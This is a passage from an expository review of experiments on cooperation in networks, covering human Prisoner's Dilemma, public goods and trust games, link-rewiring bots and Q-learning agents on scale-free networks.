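The moody pattern also appears in groups other than Spanish teenagers. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, count at least five experiments that show it, including one with people aged 17 to 87 at a fair in Barcelona. They also simulated players who began with different versions of the moody rule and adjusted them over time. The simulations did not reproduce what people do when players copied one another's versions, including by imitate-the-best, but came close when each player learned only from its own payoffs.

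It is hard to tell whether people react to their neighbours' behaviour or just to their own earnings, because a player's payoff shows how many neighbours cooperated. A defector who earns 30 in the Spanish game must have had three cooperating neighbours. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues point out this ambiguity and suggest designing future experiments to remove it. They favour an explanation in which people weigh their own earnings against a social norm of cooperating, which has more force when others follow it. Neither explanation involves a neighbour's wealth.

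Other experiments on fixed networks have produced less cooperation than the models predict. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed 400 people in 25 groups playing on lattices, some fixed and some reshuffled after each interaction. They report substantially less cooperation than in theoretical models. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), groups started at an average of 69.5% cooperation, and those on fixed networks fell to 42.8% by the 15th and last round.

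### When fixed ties kept cooperation stable

Fixed ties may still help despite these declines. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) noticed that most earlier experiments had not met the theoretical condition b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours, and designed two that did.

The players formed a ring, each linked to the nearest one, two or three people on each side. As in the Spanish experiment, each player made one choice per round, which applied to all their neighbours. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour to give each of them b points, so every link was a Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, players saw their neighbours' choices and total payoffs.

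In the first experiment, 109 people recruited at Yale University played 50 rounds in small groups, with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Cooperation remained high and stable when the neighbours stayed the same, but declined when the experimenters reshuffled positions every round. The difference was statistically significant in the second half of the game (p = 0.039), but the evidence was modest because there were only 13 sessions.

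The second experiment was larger, with 1,163 people recruited online for games of 15 rounds. Rand and colleagues combined three values of b/c with three numbers of neighbours and ran four sessions of each combination. Taken together, the combinations with b/c above k had stable cooperation in the second half of the game. In the others, cooperation kept falling, and it did no better when b/c equalled k than when b/c was lower. Reshuffling again made cooperation decline even where b/c exceeded k. Whether b/c exceeded k still mattered after Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c itself, so the higher return on cooperation does not by itself explain the result.

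Cooperators came to have more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, but only where b/c exceeded k. In those games, defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. The models produce a similar pattern, but people were not necessarily copying successful neighbours. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may keep cooperating as long as they do not lose by it. The table shows how many points a cooperator earns in a round when exactly one neighbour cooperates.

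| Neighbours | b/c = 2 | b/c = 4 | b/c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | −40 | −20 | 0 |

The entries are positive exactly where b/c exceeds k. In those three combinations, one cooperating neighbour is enough to leave a cooperator better off than if nobody had cooperated. Someone who used this test to decide whether to cooperate would behave much as the theorem predicts, without looking at anyone else's payoff.

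The Spanish experiment is harder to explain, because it also met the condition. Its payoffs do not reduce to a single benefit and cost, but Rand and colleagues use a generalised ratio,

(R + T − P − S) / (T + P − R − S),

which is 17/3, or about 5.7, for payoffs of 7, 10 and 0. The lattice had four neighbours per player and the other network a mean degree of 3.13. Even the average degree of a neighbour, the rough substitute for k on a network with hubs, was only about 4.6 by the formula for generating the network. Yet cooperation fell on both networks. The idea that people cooperate as long as they do not lose fails here too, because a cooperator in the Spanish game could never earn less than zero.

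Rand and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the comparison. The Spanish team ran each network only once, so there are only two independent observations. The players were also school pupils, who may have experimented more. Experimenting breaks up groups of cooperators, and theory predicts that it raises the b/c ratio needed to sustain them.

The published figures support the second explanation. Where b/c exceeded k, Rand and colleagues' players switched to defection only 5.1% of the time when they and all their neighbours had just cooperated. The fitted line for the Spanish lattice gives a rate of about 42% in the same situation. For players with four neighbours, the lower rate raises the b/c that theory requires from 4 to 4.99. The Spanish rate would raise it much further, probably above 5.7. These figures do not explain why the pupils switched so often, and the experiments also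 differed in group size, payoffs and network shape.

Every player in Rand and colleagues' experiments had the same number of links, so the experiments showed that cooperation can last without a hub but could not show whether a hub would have strengthened it. According to Takács and colleagues, possible reasons why experimental results differ from models' predictions include the position of the first cooperators, low b/c ratios, and people's habit of responding to others' cooperation regardless of payoffs.

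### Players who always cooperate

An experimenter can test whether one person's cooperation makes others cooperate by controlling that person's behaviour. Suri and Watts (2011) did this in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* by secretly having a computer play some of the positions. They used a public goods game, which is related to the Prisoner's Dilemma but lets people choose how much to give instead of choosing between two moves. Each of the 24 players had five neighbours and received 10 points per round. For each point a player gave, the player and each neighbour received 0.4 points, so the giver lost 0.6 points and the neighbours gained 2 points in total.

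In the first series, with human players only, Suri and Watts compared five networks, ranging from four separate groups of six to a random network. Giving declined over the ten rounds on all five, and the differences between networks were not significant.

In the second series, each network included four computer players, placed so that nearly every person was next to exactly one of them. People gave more than in the all-human games when the computer players always gave all 10 points, and less when they always gave nothing. Because the experimenters set the computer players' behaviour in advance, this is direct evidence that one player's cooperation can cause others to cooperate. People saw what their neighbours gave but not what those neighbours earned, so they could not have been copying the highest earners.

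The effect was moderate. For each point the computer players gave beyond what people in the same positions gave, the 20 human players together gave 0.8 to 1.4 points more, depending on the network. Each computer player had five neighbours, so this is roughly 0.2 points per neighbour.

In the third series, Suri and Watts tested whether the effect would spread beyond the computer players' direct neighbors. They put the four cooperative computer players in two adjacent pairs, which left some people two steps away from them. Those people gave slightly less than people in the same positions in the all-human games. People next to two computer players gave more than people next to none but less than people next to one. Suri and Watts suggest that people free-ride when too many of their neighbors are generous.

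Twenty games could easily miss an effect two steps away. If each person passes on a fifth of any change in a neighbour's giving, one extra point from a computer player adds 0.2 points at the first step and only 0.04 along each path at the second. Still, the result counts against any strong spread through intermediaries. The original leader model relies on such spread, since most of its followers copied the absolute leader indirectly.

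An earlier claim that cooperation spreads up to three steps does not contradict this. Suri and Watts explain that the claim came from games in which people joined new groups every round, so the "steps" partly measure how long people's own behaviour lasted. However, *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* found that both cooperation and selfishness were contagious in relatively fixed networks.

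The computer players had no more links than anyone else, so Suri and Watts did not test hubs. If each neighbour of a hub responded as strongly as these neighbours did, a cooperating hub with 20 links would raise total giving about four times as much as a cooperating player with five. A hub that gave nothing would also do more harm than a player with five links who gave nothing. Suri and Watts recommend spreading committed cooperators widely so that as many people as possible are next to one. By that reasoning, a hub is a good recruit because it has many neighbours, regardless of its wealth.

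### Central players as bridges

In the experiments so far, nobody could be removed. Van Leeuwen, Ramalingam and colleagues (*Centrality and Cooperation in Networks*, 2018) also used a public goods game, but studied what happens when a group can expel members and one member holds the group together. The 250 participants, students at the University of Amsterdam, played in groups of five for five rounds at a time, then joined new groups. Each round, a player received 50 points and decided how many to put into a common fund. For every point in the fund, each player still connected to the group received 0.6 points, so contributing a point left the giver 0.4 points worse off.

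In some groups, members could vote to exclude others after each of the first four rounds. A player who received votes from at least half of the connected members was excluded for the rest of the five rounds and earned a flat 50 points per round. In one version, everyone was linked to everyone else. In the other, one player linked two pairs that had no other connection to each other. This central player had the highest degree, with four links against two for the others, but direct links brought no extra payoff, so the position was valuable only for its betweenness.

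If one player gives nothing and the other four give everything, each of the four earns 120 points. They can exclude the free-rider and still earn 120 each, unless the free-rider is the central player. Excluding the central player splits the group into two pairs, and each remaining player earns only 60.

The table shows average contributions out of 50. The central position was assigned at random and had no special function in the first two versions.

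| Version of the game | Player in the central position | Other players |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusion, everyone linked | 26.7 | 25.9 |
| Exclusion, everyone linked | 34.6 | 35.0 |
| Exclusion, central player as bridge | 34.7 | 38.6 |

Central players who served as bridges gave about 10% less than the rest of their group, a statistically significant difference, but few exploited the position heavily. In the first four rounds, they often gave 40 to 44 points where others gave 45 or more, and only 6% of their contributions were 5 points or less.

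Group members were less likely to vote to exclude a player who gave nothing if that player was central. Any given member had a 46% chance of voting to exclude a central player who gave nothing, compared with 73% for another player who gave nothing. Van Leeuwen and colleagues calculate that the chance of being excluded was 26% for the central player and 70% for the other. Central players earned 3.7% more than the rest.

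Cooperation nevertheless stayed high. Groups with a bridge gave an average of 37.8 points, and groups with exclusion but no bridge gave 35.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The threat of exclusion had a clearer effect, since groups without it gave only 26.0. The bridge kept the group's benefits flowing. But the others gave more than the bridge did, so there is no sign that its example raised their contributions.

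The evidence that becoming a bridge made people less generous is weaker. Players in the central position gave almost the same amount when they were a bridge as when everyone was linked. The gap arose because the other players gave more in groups with a bridge, and that increase was not significant on its own. The experiment does show that a group can cooperate well while its most central member cooperates least.

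A central position can also make a person's contribution more useful without giving them any power over the group. In *Cooperation and Expectations in Networks*, Caria and Fafchamps (2014) had farmers in rural India play a public goods game on a star network. The central player's contributions reached more people and raised the group's total earnings more than the other players' did. On average, though, central players gave only as much as the others. The game had a single round, so they had no chance to set an example.

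### Central villagers as enforcers

People outside the laboratory know one another and will meet again, which gives a central person another kind of influence. Breza, Chandrasekhar and Larreguy (2015), in *Network Centrality and Informal Institutions*, studied this influence in 40 villages in Karnataka, India, where they already had survey data on who visited, advised, lent to and prayed with whom. They measured eigenvector centrality, which is high for people whose contacts are well connected.

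The 930 participants played a trust game, which is not a Prisoner's Dilemma because one player moves first. A sender and a receiver each started with 60 rupees. The sender could pass any amount to the receiver, the experimenters tripled it, and the receiver decided how much to return. Both could gain if the sender passed everything, but a receiver who cared only about money would return nothing. The amount sent therefore shows how fairly the sender expected to be treated.

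In some games a third villager watched, and in others the third villager could also spend money to fine the receiver, who lost 4 rupees for every rupee spent. The players knew who the others were, and the experimenters assigned roles at random. The village network mattered because the third villager might later, for example, spread word of unfair behaviour or withhold a favour. It did not determine who played with whom or what anyone earned in the game.

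Adding a third villager made no difference on average, but the villager's centrality did. When the third villager could impose fines, senders passed about 6 rupees more (21% of the average transfer of 28 rupees) if that person was at the 75th percentile of centrality instead of the 25th. Breza and colleagues attribute about two-fifths of the increase to being watched by a central person and three-fifths to that person's power to fine. The estimate for fining is more reliable, because the estimate for being watched largely disappears when they leave out controls for characteristics such as wealth and caste.

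Central enforcers helped most when the sender and receiver were not close. When the two were more than two steps apart in the village network, adding a third villager who could impose fines raised transfers by about 9% of the average if that villager was of above-average centrality, and lowered them by about 12% if the villager was less central. Being a local leader or belonging to a higher caste did not have the same effect as being central. Breza and colleagues assigned roles at random but could not assign centrality, so some unmeasured quality of central villagers, such as a reputation for fairness, may explain part of the result.

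The central villagers in these games did not cooperate or defect, so they set no example. Other people behaved more trustingly because a central person could make cheaters worse off. A later experiment that Breza and colleagues describe found a similar effect on saving. Villagers who had set a savings goal saved 35% more when another villager received regular reports on their progress, and the effect was larger when the recipient was more central.

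Being central can also protect a person directly. In *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement*, Chandrasekhar, Kinnan and Larreguy (2018) randomly paired people in 34 Indian villages for high-stakes games, some with enforced agreements and some without. Without enforcement, people cooperated more with partners who were more central. Central people may therefore receive cooperation even if they have not cooperated first.

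## Experiments with people who can change partners

When people can choose their partners, a generous person may have become central because of their earlier generosity. Experimenters record every choice and every change of link in order, so they can see whether the generosity or the central position came first.

### Leaving defectors

For *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) recruited nearly 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and put them in groups of about 20. The software made 20% of the possible links at random, so the average player started with about four neighbours. In each round, a player either paid 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100 points, or paid and gave nothing. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so its expected length was five rounds.

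In one version the links never changed, and in another the software reshuffled them every round. In the other two, the software picked pairs of players at random after each round. It told one member of each pair what the other had just done and let the first alone decide whether the two would be linked. The software picked 10% of all pairs per round in the slow version and 30% in the fast one. In a group of 20, the average player made about one decision per round in the slow version and three in the fast one.

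Cooperation declined in the fixed, reshuffled and slow versions but stayed high in the fast one. The decline on the fixed network fits the rule that cooperation is favoured when b/c > k, because the benefit was only twice the cost and players had about four neighbours.

In the fast version, players tended to break links with defectors and form them with cooperators. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2014) also report in *Know Thy Neighbor* that these networks became more uneven than the slower ones and that links between two cooperators lasted longer. Players knew little about each other except their past choices, so cooperation itself probably attracted the links. This is good evidence that cooperation leads to centrality.

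What kept people cooperating is less clear, but leaders are an unlikely explanation. Players could not see what their neighbours had earned, so they could not copy the richest one. Rand told the Harvard Gazette, in *Nice guys can finish first* (2011), that uncooperative players were twice as likely to become cooperative after someone cut them off. Links came up for review at random, which makes it more believable that losing a link caused the change. The review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) attributes the benefit of changeable links largely to defectors who try cooperating to attract new partners, even while their current neighbours defect.

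In *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011) likewise found more cooperation when participants could break links after each interaction. The links they broke tended to be with defectors.

### How far cooperation spreads between neighbours

In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan and colleagues reanalysed the 2011 data to see whether people changed their behaviour to match their neighbours'. For players who had just defected, they estimated how the chance of switching to cooperation varied with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. They did the same for cooperators switching to defection. The table converts their estimates into odds. For example, on the fixed network, a defector's odds of switching were 2.2 times as high when all the neighbours had cooperated as when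 none had.

| Version | Defector's odds of switching, all neighbours cooperated against none | Cooperator's odds of switching, all neighbours defected against none |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed links | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| Slow changes | 4.5 times | 38 times |
| Fast changes | 4.4 times | 13 times |

Cooperation and defection both spread in every version, but defection spread more strongly. Suppose each of a hub's neighbours has five neighbours, counting the hub. If the fast-version estimates are causal, the hub's switch to cooperation raises a defecting neighbour's odds of cooperating by about a third, and its switch to defection raises a cooperating neighbour's odds of defecting by about two-thirds.

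In the fast version, the spread of cooperation became statistically significant only in round 5, at about the time when players began making new links less often. In the fitted model, having all cooperating neighbours instead of none multiplied a defector's odds of switching to cooperation by 1.5 in round 2 and by 5 in round 5. By design, only about 41% of games would reach round 5. The abstract's claim that cooperation is not contagious in more dynamic networks is broader than this result.

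Jordan and colleagues suggest that players who expect to gain partners have a reason to cooperate whatever their current neighbours do. As expected, the more new neighbours a player had just gained, the less the player's switch to cooperation depended on what the neighbours had done. The explanation fits the early rounds well, but it also predicts less spread of defection in the fast version, which didn't happen. They think that people retaliate against defectors even when they lose partners by doing so.

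Their analysis also tests indirectly whether being well connected makes people cooperate. In the fast version, for a defector whose number of neighbours stayed the same from one round to the next, each extra neighbour lowered the odds of switching to cooperation by about 1%, a negligible amount. For a cooperator, each extra neighbour lowered the odds of defecting by about 6%. Each figure combines two estimates from a regression, and the paper does not test whether the combined estimates are statistically significant.

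The analysis counts a well-connected neighbour the same as any other, so it can't show whether hubs have more influence on each neighbour. The same data could help answer this because the software assigned the first links at random, which gave some players more neighbours by chance. A researcher could take the people who cooperated in the first round and check whether the neighbours of those with seven links later cooperated more than the neighbours of those with two.

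### High cooperation without hubs

Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, gave people much more control over their links. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds, and everyone started with five neighbours. Players could see what everyone in the group had done in up to five previous rounds, and chose whom to approach or drop. They needed the other person's agreement to form a link, but not to break one.

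When players could change links after every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, then collapsed near the end. A single change every third round, or three in the whole game, was enough to increase cooperation significantly. Rand and colleagues' slow version had failed to do so, but its players could not choose which links to reconsider.

When players could make three or five changes per round, the network was almost complete by round 4, with nearly everyone linked to nearly everyone else. In a complete network of 24 people, everybody has 23 links and lies on equally many shortest paths, so nobody is more central than anyone else by degree or betweenness. Yet players were cooperating at a high rate. This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that groups can cooperate without a well-connected leader, at least for several rounds.

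The result also counts against imitate-the-best, the idea that people copy the richest person they can see. If one person defects in a complete network of this size, the defector earns 161 points in the round and each of the 23 cooperators earns 87, so under imitate-the-best everyone would defect in the next round.

People rarely punished defectors by leaving them. Only 10% of link changes were deletions, and when people could change links every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of the links that defectors proposed. Cooperators still had fewer links to defectors than expected by chance, partly because they avoided making new ones. Defectors were more than twice as likely to propose a link to another defector as to a cooperator.

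The payoffs help explain why cooperators kept their links to defectors. The table shows what one link was worth per round to the person named first.

| Link | Rand and colleagues, 2011 | Wang and colleagues, first payoffs | Wang and colleagues, changed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperator with defector | −50 | −1 | −5 |
| Defector with cooperator | 100 | 7 | 7 |
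| Defector with defector | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Under the first payoffs, a cooperator who could make one change gained four points by adding a cooperator and only one by dropping a defector, so adding links was better until the network was complete. After that, dropping a defector no longer meant giving up a new link, but cooperators who met a few defectors in the later rounds still tended to start defecting rather than cut those links, and defection spread through the group. When Wang and colleagues made dropping a defector worth more than adding a cooperator, cooperators did cut their links to defectors, and cooperation was higher and lasted longer.

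Under the changed payoffs, exclusion could sustain cooperation among people, as in the simulations where cooperators can leave. There was no sign under either set of payoffs that cooperation depended on central players.

When each link has a running cost, people can't profitably link to everyone, so a centre can form. The experiments in *Core-periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks* (2011) had such a cost and let people leave partners and choose new ones. Cooperators left partners who defected, while defectors moved from partner to partner. Through cooperation and partner choice, the cooperators ended up in a dense core with the defectors around it, much as in Bara and colleagues' simulations.

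Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, ran 90 networks with 1,529 people and found the most cooperation when links could change at an intermediate rate. When links could seldom change, people kept many partners, including defectors. When links changed very often, defectors reconnected to cooperators faster than the cooperators could get away, and the cooperators responded by defecting. Defectors could also restore the links that cooperators broke in Bara and colleagues' simulations. Requiring both people's consent for a new link, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, prevents this.

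### Sorting people before they play

The experiments above count anyone who cooperated as a cooperator, but people may cooperate because of the links they have. To avoid this circularity, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell measured people's concern for others beforehand in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*. They gave 1,174 people a standard nine-item questionnaire, which classified 592 as prosocial and 475 as egoists. An average of 26 days later, 360 of them played in groups of 12. Some groups were all prosocial, some all egoist and some half of each.

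Every group played one game with fixed links and one with changeable links, in random order. The payoffs were the same as Wang and colleagues' first set, but players could treat each partner differently. Everyone started with three partners. In the changeable version, a player could drop a partner after each round and received a random new one, without being told how that person had behaved. The dropped partner got no replacement.

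Players dropped 41% of partners who defected and 15% of those who cooperated. In the mixed groups, where everyone started with three links, prosocial players had gained an average of 0.48 links by the end and egoists had lost 0.36. Players could not seek out prosocial partners, so the gap arose because they dropped prosocial players less often. Leaders in the original model also gain their advantage by keeping more of their links.

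Relationships with prosocial players lasted almost one round longer than those with egoists. This difference disappeared once the researchers took into account how often each player had cooperated with that partner. The researchers classified players before the game, and everyone started with the same number of links, so an early advantage in position can't explain the result. This experiment gives the best evidence of the group that cooperative people become more central because they cooperate. However, the differences in links were too small (3.5 instead of 2.6) to make a player a hub.

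The paper concludes that changeable links promote cooperation only among prosocial people. In groups of one type, changeable links multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 2.7 for prosocial players and 1.9 for egoists. In mixed groups, the figures were about 2.7 and 1.8. Only the figures for prosocial players were statistically significant. But the estimates for egoists are still well above 1, so the evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that changeable links clearly increase cooperation among prosocial people and may or may not do so among egoists.

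Groups made up only of egoists started at about the same level of cooperation as prosocial groups, but their cooperation then declined, even when links could change. In mixed groups, egoists cooperated more and prosocial players less than in groups of their own type, which suggests that each influenced the other. Egoists in mixed groups with changeable links also cooperated significantly more than egoists in all-egoist groups with fixed links. Prosocial players may therefore have led some egoists to cooperate, but the experiment does not show that the best-connected prosocial players had a larger effect.

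Prosocial people also needed to be able to change partners. With fixed links, one defection between two prosocial players often set off a series of retaliations. Such a series was 75% less likely when players could change partners.

### When cooperators fail to become central

A cooperator can attract partners only if other people can tell who cooperates. Antonioni and colleagues tested this by charging for that information. Players started with four neighbours and played 15 rounds. After each round, they could drop a neighbour or ask for a random new one, and both people had to accept a new link. Before deciding, a player could find out what the potential partner had just done. This information was free in one version, and in the others it cost about half, or nearly all, of what a cooperator earned from one round with another cooperator.

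| Price of information | Cooperation in the last round | Cooperators who checked a potential partner |
|---|---|---|
| Free | about 80% | 95% |
| About half the gain | 55% | just under 80% |
| Nearly all the gain | 35% | about 60% |

When information was free, the final networks consisted of densely linked cooperators and a few poorly linked defectors. At the highest price, defectors were in the majority and were fairly densely linked. At the middle price, some groups ended up like the free-information groups and others like the highest-price groups. The rules for changing links were the same throughout, so the price of information must have made the difference. With only 12 runs, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast between free and expensive information is large.

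The usual finding that cooperators become central therefore depends on people being able to find out easily what others have done. When they can't, cooperating brings fewer links, and people have less reason to cooperate.

People may also prefer partners for reasons largely unrelated to past cooperation. In Wardil and Hauert's *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* (2016), each link was a one-way gift that cost the giver one token per round and gave the receiver two. Groups of about 30 people began with no links, and each person could change up to two of their own gifts in each of 60 rounds. By the end, the average person was giving to more than 60% of the others.

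People who gave to more recipients also received from more givers, and the two numbers rose and fell together. This could mean that generous people attract more gifts, or that people become more generous when they receive more. Wardil and Hauert say they cannot tell from their data which came first.

Participants tended to favor people who earned less than they did. About 60% of new gifts went to people who were earning less than the giver, and most of the gifts that people withdrew had been going to someone who was earning more. No rich group of central players formed. The leader model, by contrast, needs a high payoff to make an agent more influential.

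Melamed, Simpson and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, found that people favour the wealthy when wealth makes someone a more useful partner. The experiment had 1,080 participants in 40 networks of about 27 people, and each person started with about four links. In each round, players chose one amount, from 0 to 50 units, to give to each of their partners. The same level of cooperation could bring the recipient a larger benefit if it came from a wealthier partner.

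People cooperated more when their partners were wealthier, and they tried to link to wealthier people. Players could not set a different amount for each partner, so those with richer neighbours presumably gave more to all their neighbours. Both tendencies increased inequality in the network.

A wealthy person can thus end up with many links and cooperative neighbours, like a leader with followers. But people link to and cooperate with them to gain and keep a valuable partner. Wealth can therefore produce both the central position and the cooperation around it, even if neither causes the other. Wealth plays a role in human cooperation in the experiment, as it does in the leader model, but because of what people hope to receive from a rich partner rather than because they copy that partner's strategy.

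### Software agents that change the links

Researchers have also added software to human groups to test whether changing the links can raise cooperation. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a public goods game. Some groups included bots, simple programs that had only local information. The most successful bots rearranged nearby links by intervening in people's choice of partners.

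In groups with these bots, cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end. Bots that played tit-for-tat, cooperating or defecting based on what others had done, were less effective. This suggests that changing the links raised cooperation more than setting an example did. Even one bot could raise cooperation by using a mixed strategy that helped cooperators form clusters. The gain therefore did not require a bot that many people followed, although cooperators ended up more closely linked to one another.

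In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee and colleagues trained a software "social planner" in simulations to recommend which links a group should make or break, then tested it on 208 people in groups of 16. Cooperation was 77.7% in the last round, compared with 42.8% on fixed networks. The planner did not play the game, so it could not have led by example, and its recommendations about links must have produced the gain.

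The planner tended to move defectors into small neighbourhoods made up mostly of cooperators, rather than simply isolating them. This encouraged the defectors to cooperate. A defector there has few people to exploit and sees nearly everyone nearby cooperating. If the defector then starts to cooperate, the neighbours may well be the cause, but they need not be hubs.

On fixed networks, by contrast, planted contributors directly raised their neighbours' giving. To test whether central cooperators have a larger effect when people can change partners, an experimenter could plant computer players that always cooperate and randomly assign each either four or ten links. The experimenter would have to keep those numbers fixed during play, because the cooperative players with four links would otherwise soon attract more.

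## Experiments with reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

Leaders in the original model had followers because agents copied the neighbour with the highest payoff. Reinforcement learners instead try different moves, observe the rewards and come to favour those that bring the highest long-run reward. A learner may not observe its neighbours' payoffs, in which case a hub with a high payoff can influence it only by changing the learner's own rewards. Language models choose a move based on a description of the game, and whether they copy anyone depends on the model and the instructions.

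Several of these studies use Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run value Q of each move a in each situation s. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new situation s′, it updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ × (highest Q in s′)].

Here α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ is the weight on future rewards. Suppose α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and an agent values cooperation at 5. It cooperates, earns 1 and reaches a situation whose best move it values at 6. Its new estimate for cooperation is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 6) = 5.14. The agent usually makes the move with the higher estimate and occasionally tries a random one.

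### Learners with many neighbours

These learners can reverse the usual pattern on scale-free networks. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 11 (T = 1.1, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.1). Each round, an agent played the same move against all its neighbours, knowing how many of them had just cooperated. After two million rounds on Barabási–Albert networks, agents with four links cooperated most and hubs hardly cooperated.

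Ku and colleagues averaged payoffs over links, which removes the hubs' advantage when agents copy one another. Averaging should make little difference to reinforcement learners, because dividing all of an agent's rewards by the same number does not change which move it values more, except through its starting estimates.

The hubs' incentives do not obviously explain their defection either. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 per link and a neighbour's cooperation raises it by 1.1, so an agent gains by cooperating if this leads about one neighbour in ten to cooperate in the next round. That proportion is the same for an agent with 50 links as for one with four, but the agent with 50 links has 102 values to learn instead of ten, many of them for situations that rarely occur. This fits the explanation of Ku and colleagues, who think agents with too many neighbours struggle to form a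 stable policy and so miss opportunities for reciprocity.

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, also found that defection increased with the number of neighbours. They placed 32 learners on 100 random, 100 small-world and 100 Barabási–Albert networks, using a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. Each learner estimated its Q values with a neural network, played one randomly chosen neighbour at a time, and saw only that neighbour's previous move.

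Most random networks with more than a fifth of all possible links ended in complete mutual defection. Barabási–Albert networks also had more mutual defection when they were denser. On these networks, mutual defection never exceeded 60% of interactions when the average path between two agents was longer than three links, but it often exceeded 80% when the average path was shorter than 2.5 links.

The explanation starts with an opponent that repeats the learner's last move. With the payoffs in this experiment and γ = 0.99, always cooperating with such an opponent is worth 20, alternating is worth about 0.15, and always defecting is worth −19.5. But a learner with many neighbours is more likely to face a different strategy in its next game, which Son and colleagues compare to caring less about the future. At γ = 0.2, all three plans are worth the same, so the learner no longer has a reason to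 keep cooperating.

By this reasoning, hubs should defect more than other agents. But Son and colleagues tested this by comparing whole networks, without manipulating the hubs. The Barabási–Albert networks with the longest paths were also the sparsest, with about two links per agent, so their lower rate of mutual defection is not evidence that their hubs helped.

Path length is also hard to separate from other network features. The small-world networks all averaged four links per agent, and mutual defection rose as random rewiring shortened the paths. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster along short paths, but rewiring also breaks up tight local groups and makes degrees less equal, and either change could have contributed to the rise. In the model by Mordo and colleagues, short paths instead helped cooperation because rational players could learn of a defection sooner.

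### Learning whom to play with

In a separate experiment, Son and colleagues let each learner choose its opponent from the whole population. The learner could see each candidate's last one, five or ten moves and, in some versions, the candidate's identity. Without identities, mutual cooperation became common whatever the length of the record. With identities, fewer than 30% of interactions were mutually cooperative when learners saw only one past move, compared with more than 50% when they saw five or ten.

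Cooperators attracted more partners than exploiters did, as in the experiments with people. But being popular could make cooperation harder to sustain, because a popular cooperator had to learn to retaliate against several exploiters at once, while each exploiter only had to learn to defect against the one partner it had chosen. Partner choices were most concentrated, and cooperation was lowest, in the version with identities and one past move. The concentration may not have caused the low cooperation, but having a few very popular agents was not enough to sustain cooperation.

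Learners can also change their links during play. In *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, Weng and Lee (2025) used scale-free networks with a mean degree of 4. An agent that cooperated while its neighbour defected could learn whether to keep the link or replace it. Agents that mostly cooperated looked for other cooperators, and agents that mostly defected looked for other defectors.

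Fully adaptive rewiring raised cooperation, but intermediate waiting times between rewiring decisions could suppress it. The rewiring rule sorts cooperators together, so cooperation could have risen without leaders. The agents also chose a separate move for each neighbour, so a hub could cooperate with some and exploit others. Modellers would therefore have to define a cooperative leader by how it treats most of its neighbours.

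### Rewards that include other agents

A learner's position in the network can also matter because the designers reward the learner for other agents' success. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) studies this in Cleanup, a game in which agents collect apples from a shared area. The apples stop growing unless some agents spend time removing waste. The network determines whose apples count towards each agent's reward, not who plays with whom, since all the agents share the benefits of cleaning.

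Under one scheme, an agent's reward included the apples of all its direct neighbours. Under another, it included only the apples of neighbours on a shortest path to the agent with the highest betweenness. For example, in a star network with one hub and four outer agents, the first scheme counts everybody's apples in the hub's reward, and each outer agent's own apples plus the hub's in that agent's reward. The second scheme differs only in the hub's reward, which counts just the hub's own apples.

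Gao and Ventresca scored each agent from 0, for only collecting apples, to 1, for only cleaning. Under the first scheme, the star's hub scored 1 in all five runs. Under the second, the agents with the highest betweenness had mean scores between 0.007 and 0.032 across the networks. They contributed almost nothing because of the reward scheme and not their betweenness alone, so the result only weakly supports the idea that central agents tend to free-ride, as people who served as bridges did to a small extent.

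The generous hubs were not obviously leaders either, since agents with fewer neighbours to care about tended to collect apples while the hubs cleaned. On a network where two agents tied for the most links, one always cleaned, and the other cleaned in some runs but only collected apples in others. One central agent's cleaning may thus replace cleaning by others, because clean water benefits everyone regardless of who cleaned it.

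In a second game, Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many, and agents can fine one another. A fine reduces the punisher's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Under the scheme that counted all direct neighbours' apples, the star's hub learned to punish overuse in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents fined one another indiscriminately, and the group earned less than on any other network. The hub's punishment may have prevented indiscriminate fines in the first two runs, or these fines may have kept the hub from learning to punish in the other three.

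### A cooperator at the centre of a gossip network

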